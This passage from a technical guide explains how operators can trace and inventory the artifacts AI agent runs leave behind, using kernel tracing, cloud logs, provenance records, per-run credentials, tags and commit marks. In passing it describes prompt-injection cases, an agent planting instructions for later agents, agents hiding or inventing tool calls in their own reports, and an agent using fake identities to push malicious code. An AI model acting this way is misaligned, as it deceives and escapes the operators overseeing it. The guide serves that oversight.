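The main drawback for an inventory is the volume of records. In one test, where a hidden instruction led an agent to send a password file to an outside server, AgentSight collected 521 events and merged them into 37. A team of six agents generated 3,153 events even after merging. Most such events leave no artifact, because programs constantly read files and start short-lived processes.

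A process tree also fails when another program later runs something that the agent wrote. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and adds it to cron, the standard Linux scheduler, which starts the script an hour later. Cron is not a descendant of the agent, and the delay is much longer than AgentSight's time window, so nothing connects the script's actions to the agent.

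AgentLoupe solves this by attaching labels to files as well as processes:

1. When the agent sends the model a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives the agent's process a label for that exchange.
2. Any process that it starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file.
4. When another process later opens or executes the file, that process receives the label.

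In the cron example, the label passes from the agent to the script and then to the process that cron starts. Bao and colleagues also tested a case in which one agent wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md and an agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe gave the later session its own label and recorded a link to the earlier one. The new line in the load test's instruction file (3) could affect later runs in the same way, and few other records would show the connection.

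AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. It traced both test cases correctly, but Bao and colleagues built those cases as demonstrations and haven't measured how often the labels are wrong. Labels can also spread too widely. If a labelled process writes to a file that many programs read, all those programs may appear to be acting because of the agent. AgentLoupe has rules to limit this, including a fresh label for each independent prompt, but the researchers acknowledge that the risk remains.

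The labels also exist only on one machine, so they couldn't follow the scheduled job (9), which runs on the cloud provider's computers. AgentLoupe keeps them in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them unless the operator had saved them elsewhere.

### The cloud provider's log and the network exit

A control-plane log is the cloud provider's record of requests to manage resources, and it covers activity that the operating system's records don't. It includes requests from the agent's commands, scripts and other cloud services. The operator of the load test would learn about the scheduled job (9) and the log store (10) from this log. The disk (7) may have its own entry or appear in the entry for the virtual machine.

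The log covers resource management but omits most of what happens inside the resources. If the agent creates a virtual machine and then writes files on it, only the machine's creation appears. Providers often log requests to read or write stored data separately, and customers may have to turn that logging on. Each entry also identifies a credential rather than a run. Because a cloud service created the log store, the entry for it may name that service's identity instead of the agent's.

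The remaining capture point is the network exit, through which all traffic leaves the workspace. GitHub's *Artifacts*, which documents the records its Agentic Workflows produce, describes a log of the domains an agent tried to reach and whether the firewall allowed each connection. A separate audit trail records which rules applied.

In the load test, such a log would show that something in the workspace contacted the paste site. If the connection was encrypted and the proxy (the program that relays the traffic) didn't decrypt it, the log wouldn't contain the pasted text or the address of the new page. The operator would know that a paste may exist and roughly when it would have been created, but would still have to find it.

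The network log at the workspace's exit also records only the workspace's traffic. The virtual machine (6) has its own connection to the internet, so if the agent had run the script there, the paste wouldn't appear in that log. An operator who relies on network records therefore needs them for every machine that the agent can create.

### Putting the records into one form

Different capture points produce records in different formats, so the operator needs a common structure to search them together. The most established is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It has three basic classes. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a cloud resource. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a command. An agent is a person, an organisation or software with responsibility for an activity, so an AI agent is only one kind of PROV agent.

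PROV connects these classes with named relations. An entity *was generated by* an activity and *was attributed to* an agent, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard with types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. An operator can then trace an artifact back to the prompt that led to it.

A simplified record for the scheduled job (9) could look like this:

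```
entity(job-9, type="scheduled cloud job")
entity(script, type="file")
activity(model-call, run="load-test")
activity(tool-call, run="load-test")
activity(script-execution, run="load-test")
agent(test-agent, type="AI agent")
agent(company, type="organisation")

wasGeneratedBy(job-9, script-execution)
used(script-execution, script)
wasInformedBy(script-execution, tool-call)
wasInformedBy(tool-call, model-call)
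wasAssociatedWith(tool-call, test-agent)
wasAttributedTo(job-9, test-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(test-agent, company)
```

The relation wasInformedBy means that one activity depended on something another activity produced. Here the model's response led to the tool call, which started the script. The lines in this record would normally come from several capture points. The harness records the model call and tool call, the operating system records the script's execution, and the control-plane log records the job's existence.

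To find everything that the run generated, the operator selects every entity whose generating activity belongs to the run:

```
SELECT wasGeneratedBy.entity
FROM wasGeneratedBy
JOIN activity ON wasGeneratedBy.activity = activity.id
WHERE activity.run = 'load-test'
```

This isn't yet an inventory, because some of the results may no longer exist and the query omits deletions of older things. PROV has a relation for the end of an entity, wasInvalidatedBy, which can fix both problems. If G is the set of entities that the run generated, X is the set of entities that no longer exist, and D is the set of earlier entities that the run deleted, then

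inventory = (G \ X) ∪ D

PROV can treat a modified file as a new entity derived from the old one, so G already includes modifications. The formula can still miss things the scheduled job creates later, because those activities happen after the run and may not be labeled with its name. The operator could follow every later activity that used something from the run, but that would also include a colleague merely opening one of the agent's files. It makes more sense to list later consequences separately and check each link.

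Even a good data model can't supply facts that nobody captured. In PROV-AGENT, developers add a short marker to each tool's code, and the system then saves that tool's inputs and outputs automatically. For a tool that runs `setup.sh`, it would presumably record one tool execution and its printed output, but not separate entities for the five artifacts. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a planned metal 3D-printing workflow, in which an AI agent's decision about one layer influences the next. The demonstration was preliminary and didn't measure how many artifacts the records missed.

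### What the standards leave open

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for AI. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes them as covering model calls, agent activity and tool executions. Each becomes a span, a timed record of one operation. The shared conventions make it easier to combine logs from different products, but because spans record operations, the operator still has to work out which artifacts each tool execution left behind.

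*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and tracing agents' behaviour. It lists a unified format for these records as an open problem. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain of provenance, and few of the systems report protection against tampering. Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected the works by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed relevant systems.

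The survey also proposes that each record include a field for how it was produced, similar to the labels in K-Dense BYOK. Without this field, an artifact that a model only claimed to have created can look the same in the database as one that the kernel observed. An operator who uses several agent products will probably have to convert their logs into a common format and add the field during the conversion.

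### Comparing the agent's account with independent observers

Vispute and Kadam propose an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent writes down why it took each step, what it concluded from the result and how this affected its plan. They illustrate it with an agent that investigates failures in computer systems. They acknowledge that the agent may invent a neat explanation afterwards or write something plausible but empty. An unreliable account can still be useful if the operator has something to check it against.

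They therefore add three observers whose logs the agent can read but not change:

- A proxy around each tool server logs every request and response.
- A hook in the Bash shell logs each command before it runs.
- A file watcher logs files that the agent creates, changes or deletes in its working folders.

After the run, a separate program compares these logs with the agent's record. The agent may have hidden a call that was logged but not reported, or fabricated one that was reported but not logged. The program also checks the details of matching calls for errors. In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but its request named Ashburn.

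The result is a fidelity score from 0 to 1. Suppose, for example, that the observers log twelve calls, the agent reports ten, and nine match. The agent's record covers 75% of the logged calls and misses three, and one of its ten reported calls has no independent support. Vispute and Kadam include rates like these in the score, but they don't say how to weight them.

The score measures how closely the agent's record agrees with the logs, not whether the inventory is complete. If an agent reports that it ran `bash setup.sh`, the Bash hook may still log every command inside the script, and the comparison could count those commands as hidden even though the agent concealed nothing. If the script were written in Python, the hook would log only the command that started it, and an equally honest report could score higher. The score components listed in the paper cover tool calls and shell commands,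 with no separate component for files.

For an inventory, the unmatched entries are probably more useful than the score. A new file that the watcher logged but the agent didn't report is a candidate artifact that someone can inspect. Vispute and Kadam plan to evaluate the score but haven't reported results yet, so its accuracy in practice is unknown.

### What GitHub and GitLab record

Commercial platforms already collect several of these records. Their terminology is confusing because GitHub and GitLab both call a session's stored records "artifacts", while an inventory covers what the session created.

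Agentic Workflows, which run agents within GitHub's automation service, save the prompt, the agent's logs, the network log and records from a tool gateway. The compact usage summary records each tool call's time, server, tool, request and response sizes, duration and outcome. It deliberately omits the content, so an operator can see that a call succeeded but needs the more detailed logs to learn what it created.

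The most useful record for an inventory is the manifest of "safe outputs". These are changes, such as new issues or pull requests, that the agent requests and a separate step carries out. Since GitHub's own software processes them, the list doesn't depend on the agent's memory. However, it includes only changes made through the approved route, so finding a script that posted to an outside site would require the network log.

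GitLab has a dashboard in beta that shows which agents ran, who used them and which projects they touched. For GitLab's own agents, a session record includes the developer's prompt, the tools, the model and the project that the agent changed. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists eleven types of event, covering the start and end of sessions, exchanges with the model and the user, and tool calls. No event type is specifically for creating an artifact, so the operator has to infer artifacts from tool calls and runs into the same problem with scripts.

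GitLab's proposal *DAP Session Lifecycle Audit Events* would record the creation of a session, with the human who started it as the author. This would help identify the person behind a run, but it wouldn't connect the run to a particular cloud resource.

Agents from other companies are harder to cover because they run on developers' own computers. GitLab collects Claude Code sessions through hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in the agent's work. For Cursor and Codex, a background job sends sessions every 30 minutes. If someone erases the computer between transfers, GitLab may never receive the latest session.

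Configuration can also cause missing entries. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, customers that run their own AI Gateway must set it up to forward audit events. An empty report could therefore mean that no agents ran or that nobody turned on forwarding. An operator can test forwarding by running an agent on a harmless task and checking whether the session appears.

### When the logs are missing

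An agent's output can itself carry evidence of which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which slightly adjusts a model's word choices according to a secret key, so that each agent in a group has its own pattern. Someone with the record of keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a combined text, even if the names and logs are gone.

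In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (the small units of text that models produce). In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, accuracy fell to 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. The lower accuracy is better than no evidence, but an operator couldn't base an inventory on it.

The method also works only if the patterns are in the text from the start. It could help identify which agent wrote the comment (11) or the paste (12) once somebody has found them. It can't help with the virtual machine, the disk or the access key, because they contain no generated text.

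## Giving each run an identity and tagging what it creates

Each run needs its own identity before it starts. The cloud provider's log records the credential used for a request, so if runs share a credential, the log can't show which one created the load test's access key (8). Tags, the names and values that people attach to resources to find and group them later, have the same limit. The tag `team=platform` may be accurate on every machine in the account without separating one run from the next. Searching afterwards won't help if nothing in the original request identified the run.

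### Four ways for an agent to sign in

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use a person's credentials. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as common for people to give agents their personal and work logins. Running an agent on an engineer's laptop under the engineer's own account has much the same effect. In either case, the log lists the person as the creator of everything, and that person can't prove whether they or the agent created a particular machine.

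A service account is an account for software. If several agents share one, the log distinguishes their work from people's but doesn't show which agent did what. Giving each agent its own standing identity, which stays the same from run to run, solves that problem. But it separates an agent's runs only by time. Suppose the load test runs from 14:00 to 16:00 and the same agent starts another job at 15:00. If an access key appears at 15:20, either run could have created it.

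A fresh identity for each run removes this ambiguity.

| Identity in the log | Agent or person? | Which agent? | Which run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's | No | No | No |
| A shared service account | Yes, if no person uses it | No | No |
| The agent's standing identity | Yes | Yes | Only if runs don't overlap |
| A fresh identity for each run | Yes | Yes, with a register of runs | Yes |

The register is the operator's short list of runs, giving each run's identifier, agent, task, start time and the person who requested it. Without a register, someone reading a log may see a run's new identity but have no record of what it refers to.

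A good design gives each agent one standing identity and issues a temporary credential under it for each run, with the run's identifier in the credential. Creating a permanent account for every run would be worse, because somebody would have to clean up the accounts, and companies already have many non-human identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, which outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1.

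### Issuing a credential to one run

Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an AI's identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process (which they call the workload) and the authority that somebody delegated to it. A run is closest to the workload. The most mature standard for workload identity is SPIFFE, which issues credentials to programs after checking what they are. For an agent run, the process could look like this:

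1. The operator's launcher starts a container for the run and registers its properties with the issuing service.
2. The agent's process asks for a credential.
3. The issuing service checks the process against the registered properties, such as its user account, container image and host machine.
4. The service returns a short-lived credential with an identifier such as `spiffe://company.example/load-test/run-0412`.

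The check in step 3 prevents another program on the same machine from getting the run's credential just by asking for it, but it doesn't make the identifier unique to the run. Two containers with the same image and user account could match the same registration and receive the same identifier, so the launcher has to register at least one property that differs between runs.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, offers a simpler route. A program there can take on a role, which is a set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for a named session. The session's name appears in the log entries for its requests, so if the launcher names the session `run-0412`, the operator can search the log for that name. Taking on further roles can hide the run's identifier, so the launcher should also put it in a field called source identity, which stays the same across roles. The launcher should set both values,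 because an agent that chooses its own session name could choose another run's.

The large cloud providers also sell identities designed for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint and can name a human sponsor for each one. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Identity gives an agent a workload identity and can combine it with the user's identity in one token. Google Cloud's version builds on SPIFFE and ties the identity to a deployed agent. These products mainly identify an agent or a deployment (the third row of the table), so an operator would normally still have to add a run identifier.

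### When the credential isn't proof of who used it

An identity in a log is reliable only if nobody else could have used it. API keys and many access tokens are bearer credentials, meaning a service accepts them from anyone who presents them. NIST's post notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. If the load-test agent prints its token into a log that colleagues can read, a later request with that token will appear to come from the run.

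Proof-of-possession credentials reduce this risk. The agent's software signs each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) recommends short-lived credentials bound to a key in this way. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credential, because a malicious instruction in a web page could cause the model to reveal it. The scaffolding should hold the credential and use it on the model's behalf. This protection is weaker if the agent has a shell, because its commands may be able to read whatever the scaffolding can.

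A run can also act under identities other than its own. Anyone who uses the access key (8) appears in the log under the key's identity. A program on the virtual machine (6) may use an identity that belongs to the machine, and the scheduled job (9) probably has one too. A search for `run-0412` alone would miss everything created through them. The operator has to expand the search in rounds. If I₀ contains only the run's identity, then

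Iₙ₊₁ = Iₙ ∪ {identities that members of Iₙ created or set up for use}

The search ends when a round adds nothing new. The method works well if the run's machines and jobs have their own identities. If the agent gave its machine a role that forty other machines share, the search would also bring in all their work.

The method can't find identities outside the operator's systems. Infosecurity Magazine describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The operator's register would not contain those identities, even if the operator had issued the original credential carefully.

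### Naming the person and the agent in one token

An outside service can't tell from a run's identity whose request the agent is carrying out, although the operator has this information in its register. Delegation solves this by naming both the run and the requester in the token.

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. An extension from 2020, called token exchange, adds delegation. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and receives a new token in return. For the load test it might contain:

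```
{
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "load-test/run-0412" }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) claim identifies the person the agent is acting for, and the `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent. If the agent had reused the engineer's token, the token would have no `act` claim, and the service would record only the engineer.

When the agent starts a subagent, the subagent can exchange the token again. The new actor goes on the outside and the earlier one moves inside:

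```
{
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "load-test/run-0412/sub-1",
    "act": { "sub": "load-test/run-0412" }
  }
}
```

The *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), specifies how to read such a chain. The innermost actor received the authority first, and the outermost is acting now. Here the engineer delegated to the run, which delegated to its subagent.

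Subagents don't always exchange tokens. If a subagent uses its parent's token, it doesn't appear in the chain, but its artifacts still appear under the right run. That is tolerable for an inventory, because a run includes its subagents. It is a bigger problem if a subagent gets a separate credential, perhaps from a key in a configuration file, because its artifacts then appear under an identity with no recorded connection to the run.

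Attribution can fail even when every subagent uses the chain correctly. Under the token exchange standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request considers only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information, so a service has little reason to store them. A service that logs only the outer `sub` omits the agent and attributes the machine to the engineer. Operators should check which claims their services log before relying on delegation for attribution.

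An identifier can also appear twice in the chain if one agent exchanges its token twice, and the standard has no rule about keeping or merging the duplicates. An agent that starts a copy of itself under the same identifier produces the same pattern. Giving each subagent a distinct identifier, as in the example above, lets the operator tell the two cases apart.

McGuinness points out in *OAuth Actor Receipts* that the recipient of a chain usually has to trust the latest token issuer to have preserved the earlier actors accurately. This is a smaller assumption inside one company, where the same server may issue every token, than when a token has crossed several organisations. McGuinness proposes optional signed receipts that would let the recipient check earlier steps independently.

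*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found no interoperable rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating an actor chain across token exchanges, and proposes six sets of rules. One discloses the full chain, another a subset of it, and another only the current actor. Limiting disclosure protects privacy, but it also limits what an outside service can contribute to an inventory. If the issue tracker's host receives only the current actor's identity, it can't help the operator trace the comment (11) back through two subagents.

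A shared identifier could connect the records without putting the full chain in every log. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services each record their own part of an interaction, along with a correlation identifier. Separate delegation records would show who gave authority to whom, with what scope and limits, and no participant could remove or reorder earlier actors. The operator could then collect every record with the load test's identifier, including those from subagents. This requires outside services to store the identifier and share their records, and a public paste site has no obvious reason to do either.

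### NIST and the IETF in late 2026

Work at both organisations was still early in autumn 2026. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began with a set of questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including whether an agent's identity metadata should be ephemeral (for instance, dependent on the task) or fixed. This is close to the choice between a new identity for each run and one that persists across runs. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on the feedback.

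In mid-November the project was still collecting comments and had not yet released a draft project description. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a summary of the responses and an online resource hub. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". In its post, NIST argues that agents should have unique identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them, and that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials.

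The IETF has more technical detail and many competing proposals. According to the minutes of its OAuth working group (IETF, 2026), a participant counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them about how delegation should work. The count is approximate because the participant had asked Claude to find and sort the drafts, but the group clearly had more proposals than it could easily read.

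The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further than most. The IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) adopted it, and by September a group document had replaced it. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change considerably. API Evangelist, a site that follows programming interfaces, noted that no WIMSE document had yet become an RFC, the IETF's format for finished standards. Even so, Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

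The July version of the draft requires exactly one workload identifier for each agent, which could mean one per run or one per deployment. The draft defines an agent as a workload that operates until it reaches a terminating condition, which suggests a run, but it also says the identifier should stay stable for the lifetime of the workload identity. An operator who needs to separate runs should distinguish them in its own system and not assume that complying with the draft will do so.

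The draft also sets a minimum for audit records. Each must include:

- the agent's identifier and, if there is one, the user or system it acts for
- the resource or tool, the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier that connects related requests
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

These fields record who asked for what, and on whose behalf, but they don't explicitly include the identifier of any resource the request created. The draft also puts the agent's name in the `client_id` claim instead of `act`, so searching for only one may miss requests that use the other.

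### Tagging what the run creates

A log connects a run to the requests it made. A tag puts the connection on the resource itself, where it can survive after the log has expired. The operator first decides which tags every resource must have. Five are enough for most inventories:

| Tag | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `run` | `run-0412` | Listing everything from one run |
| `agent` | `load-test` | Comparing runs of the same agent |
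| `owner` | `platform-team` | Finding someone who can decide what to keep |
| `purpose` | `load test of web service` | Judging whether the resource is still needed |
| `expiry` | `2026-11-20` | Finding resources that should be gone |

Tag names need consistent spelling and capitalization, because some systems treat `Run` and `run` as different tags. A team is a better owner than a person, because a person may leave the company before the resource expires. The expiry tag has no effect unless another program reads it and acts on it.

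The operator's platform should supply the tag values, because an agent that writes its own tags may omit one, misspell the run's identifier or copy an old value from an example in the repository. The launcher already has the correct values, so it can attach them to the run's temporary credentials, and the tool that creates resources can copy them into each request. The tool should include the tags in the creation request itself, because if it tags a machine in a second request, a crash between the two leaves the machine untagged.

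Next, the provider has to refuse requests without the right tags. On AWS, the following rule on the agent's role blocks the launch of a machine unless its run tag matches the one on the session:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "aws:RequestTag/run": "${aws:PrincipalTag/run}"
    }
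  }
}
```

`RequestTag` is the value in the request, and `PrincipalTag` is the value that the launcher attached to the run's session. The rule blocks requests that omit the tag or use another run's tag. It also applies to scripts that call AWS directly with the run's credentials, which would bypass a check that existed only in the agent's creation tool. The operator also has to stop the agent from changing the run tag later.

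Microsoft's cloud, Azure, can also refuse requests to create untagged resources, or it can copy a missing tag from the group that contains the resource. Copying the tag interrupts the agent less often, but refusing the request makes the mistake visible. After a refusal, the agent may try another service that has no such rule.

Finally, the operator searches for `run=run-0412`. AWS's main search for tagged resources covers one geographical region at a time. If the agent created a machine outside the company's normal region, a search of that region won't find it, so the operator has to search every region the account can use.

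### What a tag search misses

In the invented load test, the company requires tags on machines, disks and credentials. If the disk inherits the virtual machine's tag, a search finds the machine (6), the disk (7) and the access key (8), but misses the scheduled job (9) and the log store (10). The search therefore finds three of the five artifacts in the cloud account (60%) and three of all twelve (25%). If the disk doesn't inherit the tag, the figures fall to 40% and 17%.

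The two omissions have different causes. A script created the scheduled job through a service that the company's tagging rule didn't cover. Such rules often apply only to particular services or actions, so each new service an agent can reach may need another rule. A cloud service created the log store under its own identity, so a rule on the agent's role doesn't apply to it. A stricter, account-wide rule might stop that service from working.

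Child resources often end up without tags. Tagging an AWS virtual machine doesn't tag its disks, so the request has to include tags for both. On Azure, resources don't inherit tags from their group unless the operator sets up a policy that copies them. To find missing tags, the operator can have an agent create one resource of each kind it normally uses, then list the whole account and check which child resources lack tags.

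Some things can't be tagged. AWS, for example, lets users tag the user account that holds an access key but not the key itself, so the load test's key counts as found only because the company tags its account. If an agent adds a second key to an existing account, a tag search will probably miss it. Changes to existing resources are also hard to tag. An agent that opens a port in a colleague's firewall hasn't created anything to tag, and replacing the firewall's run tag would wrongly attribute the whole firewall to the agent.

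Tags can also be wrong. A colleague may copy the load-test machine's settings, including `run=run-0412`, to start another machine. That lowers precision because the search now lists a machine the agent never created. Someone tidying up the account may replace old run tags with a standard value, which lowers recall. To catch both errors, the operator can compare each resource's run tag with the identity in the log entry for its creation. If they differ, the log is usually the better evidence of who created the resource, because people can edit a tag afterwards.

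A company's overall tag coverage is a poor measure of how well its agents' resources are tagged. Suppose an account has 200 resources that people created, all correctly tagged, and the five from the load test, three of them tagged. Coverage is 203 of 205, or 99%, yet the operator would miss 40% of the agent's resources. The untagged resources are also the most likely to come from scripts and automatic services, which are the hardest to trace by other means. A more useful method is to take a sample of runs, list every resource the log shows they created, and count how many have the right run tag. This still omits anything absent from the log, but it measures tagging on agents' work.

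### Links that the system maintains

A tag is a label that someone attached to a resource, and a wrong tag usually doesn't affect how the cloud provider works. Some systems keep their own records of which resource belongs to which because they need them to operate, and these records tend to be more reliable than tags.

Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, uses owner references to record which object manages another. If an engineer asks for three copies of a program, Kubernetes creates an object to manage the copies, then creates the copies, each with a reference to that object. The reference includes a unique identifier as well as a name, so a new object with the same name doesn't become the owner of the old one's copies. An operator can start each agent run as a Kubernetes job and use the references to find everything that the job's controller created. Deleting the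 job can also delete those objects.

Owner references don't cover everything an agent creates. Kubernetes adds them when its own controllers create objects. If an agent inside a container creates a Kubernetes object, the object has no owner reference unless the agent's software or another controller adds one. Kubernetes also leaves owner references off some storage by default, so that deleting a database program doesn't delete its data. Resources outside Kubernetes, such as the comment (11), can't have one.

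HashiCorp's Vault is a program that stores and issues credentials. When an agent asks for temporary access to a database, Vault can create a username and password and record them with a lease, which has an identifier and an expiry time. Vault also connects the lease to the token that requested it, so ending the token ends the access. If each run requests credentials through its own role in Vault, an administrator can list that run's leases together. Otsuka and colleagues note that recent versions accept SPIFFE credentials directly, so `run-0412` can request the lease using the identity that the launcher issued to it.

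The load-test agent created its access key (8) with a direct command to the cloud provider, so Vault has no record of it. If the agent had obtained the key from Vault, the key would have a lease and the operator wouldn't need a tag to find it. But a lease covers only the credential, not what somebody creates with it.

Azure's resource groups offer a similar link for ordinary cloud resources. Most Azure resources must belong to a group, so an operator can create a group for each run and restrict the agent to it. The operator can then find even untagged resources by listing the group. One exception is Azure's Kubernetes service, which puts the machines it creates in a separate group. The operator has to follow the service's link to that group, or the list will omit those machines.

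## Attributing code: commit marks, bot accounts and detection without marks

Many coding agents mark their commits and pull requests by default, and anyone can search public repositories for the marks. Researchers have therefore measured attribution better in code than in cloud accounts or on other people's websites. Their results apply directly to the load test's commit (4) and pull request (5), and they show how much an operator can miss by relying on one kind of mark.

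### The marks and who writes them

Git saves an author's name, an email address and a message with every commit. The person or program making the commit can choose all three. Hosting sites such as GitHub provide other places for marks, including the account that opened a pull request and the name of its branch (a separate line of development).

| Mark | Example | Who writes it | How it goes missing |
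|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account as author | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | The agent's service | A developer runs the agent under their own account |
| Suffix on the author's name | `(aider)` | The tool or the developer | The developer leaves it off |
| Co-author trailer, a structured line at the end of the message | `Co-Authored-By: Claude` | The agent or the code editor | A setting, an instruction to the agent, or an edit to the message |
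| Signature text | `Generated by Replit` | The tool's message template | An edit to the message |
| Branch name | `codex/fix-login` | The tool, or anyone who names a branch | The developer picks another name |
| Link to the session | A `chatgpt.com/codex` address in a pull request | The agent's service | Someone deletes it from the description |
| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursorrules` | The developer or the agent | The developer tells Git to ignore it |

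Users can switch off several of these marks. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. A developer can also tell the agent not to sign. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* mentions instruction files that forbid agents from ever signing commits. More than 40% of the projects with some trace of a coding agent had no trace in their commits.

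Branch names are weak evidence because anyone can choose them. A developer working on a text cursor might name a branch `cursor/blink-rate`. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, began with 4,563,819 pull requests that a broad search had linked to an agent. They kept only those linked by text that the agent itself produces or by an account that its vendor controls. This removed 38% of the candidates, nearly all because a branch name was the only evidence. Many of the removed pull requests may still be agents' work, so the stricter rule probably raised precision but lowered recall.

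Marks can also be false. In 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code began adding a Copilot co-author trailer to commit messages by default. According to heise online's *WTF*, using any Copilot feature in a change could trigger it, including line completion, and some users who deleted the trailer found it restored in the published commit message. It's FOSS reports that the trailer appeared even when Copilot was not in use. Microsoft later fixed this and turned the setting off by default.

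By then, false marks had reached real projects. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, an issue on the code site of the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, is a request to remove one such trailer. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, including the message, so correcting the message creates a new commit with a new identifier. An inventory that lists the old identifier then needs updating.

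### A census of 180 million repositories

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) measured how much each kind of mark reveals. They searched World of Code, an index of more than 180 million Git repositories, using snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four types of trace and checked 495 hits by hand to see how often each search was right.

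| Type of trace | What they searched for | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bot account | Known email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Signature in the message | Text patterns, including trailers | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Suffix on the author's name | Name patterns | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file only | File names | Not checked | 92.0% |

Each percentage is based on 38 to 95 labels, so differences of a few points mean little. Some errors occur because a search for authors named Claude finds people with that name. None of the eight such hits checked from October 2025 was the agent.

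A small mistake in a search pattern can also make it miss nearly all the commits it should find. The first pattern for Replit, a service that builds applications, matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. After the hand-checking exposed the mistake, a corrected pattern matched 312,705. Operators who write such a search should test it on commits they know an agent made.

Searches for bot accounts and message signatures together found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 snapshot. The bot account search alone found 28,154, or 3.3%. Most of these also had a signature in the message, so the account search added only about 6,000 commits to the message search's results. Claude Code would have ranked fifth among the agents instead of second based on its bot account alone.

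Khosravani and Mockus also compared their results with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. For the period both covered, the commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, 79% of which a census of pull requests would have missed. But of the 84,704 repositories that AIDev lists with pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, the commit search found only 37.

The way developers merge code explains much of this. Claude Code usually commits directly, with its trailer in the commit message. Codex works on OpenAI's servers and submits pull requests, which developers often squash-merge. A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit, which can remove the agent's marks. The load test's commit (4) could lose its mark this way when someone merges the pull request (5).

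The choice of search also affects what agents appear to do. Devin, for example, both commits directly and opens pull requests. Among its changes with a standard label for their type, new features made up 45% of pull requests but 21% of direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. An operator who samples only pull requests could therefore misjudge what kinds of work its agents do, as well as miss some of that work.

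### Why the total is a lower bound

The 3.3% is a share of the commits that the searches found, and nobody knows how many they missed. Khosravani and Mockus call their total a lower bound because it omits every commit without a recognised mark. A commit can lack a mark because the developer turned attribution off, committed the agent's work by hand or squash-merged it. World of Code also lacks some commits from near the end of each snapshot. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many items are missing from both, but two searches that depend on the same attribution settings will tend to miss the same commits.

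Configuration files give some idea of how much agent use goes unmarked. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a Claude configuration file, and 63.6% of these also had at least one commit with a Claude mark. The other 36.4% may have used the agent without marking its commits, or may have added the file and never used the agent.

False hits complicate the claim of a lower bound. If the precision of message signatures in October 2025 (77.6% without Replit) applied to Claude Code, about 666,000 of the 850,157 commits would be genuine, and 4.2% of those would come from the bot account. This correction is rough because the precision figure pools several agents, but a search by account would still miss more than nine in ten genuine commits.

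### Telling agents apart

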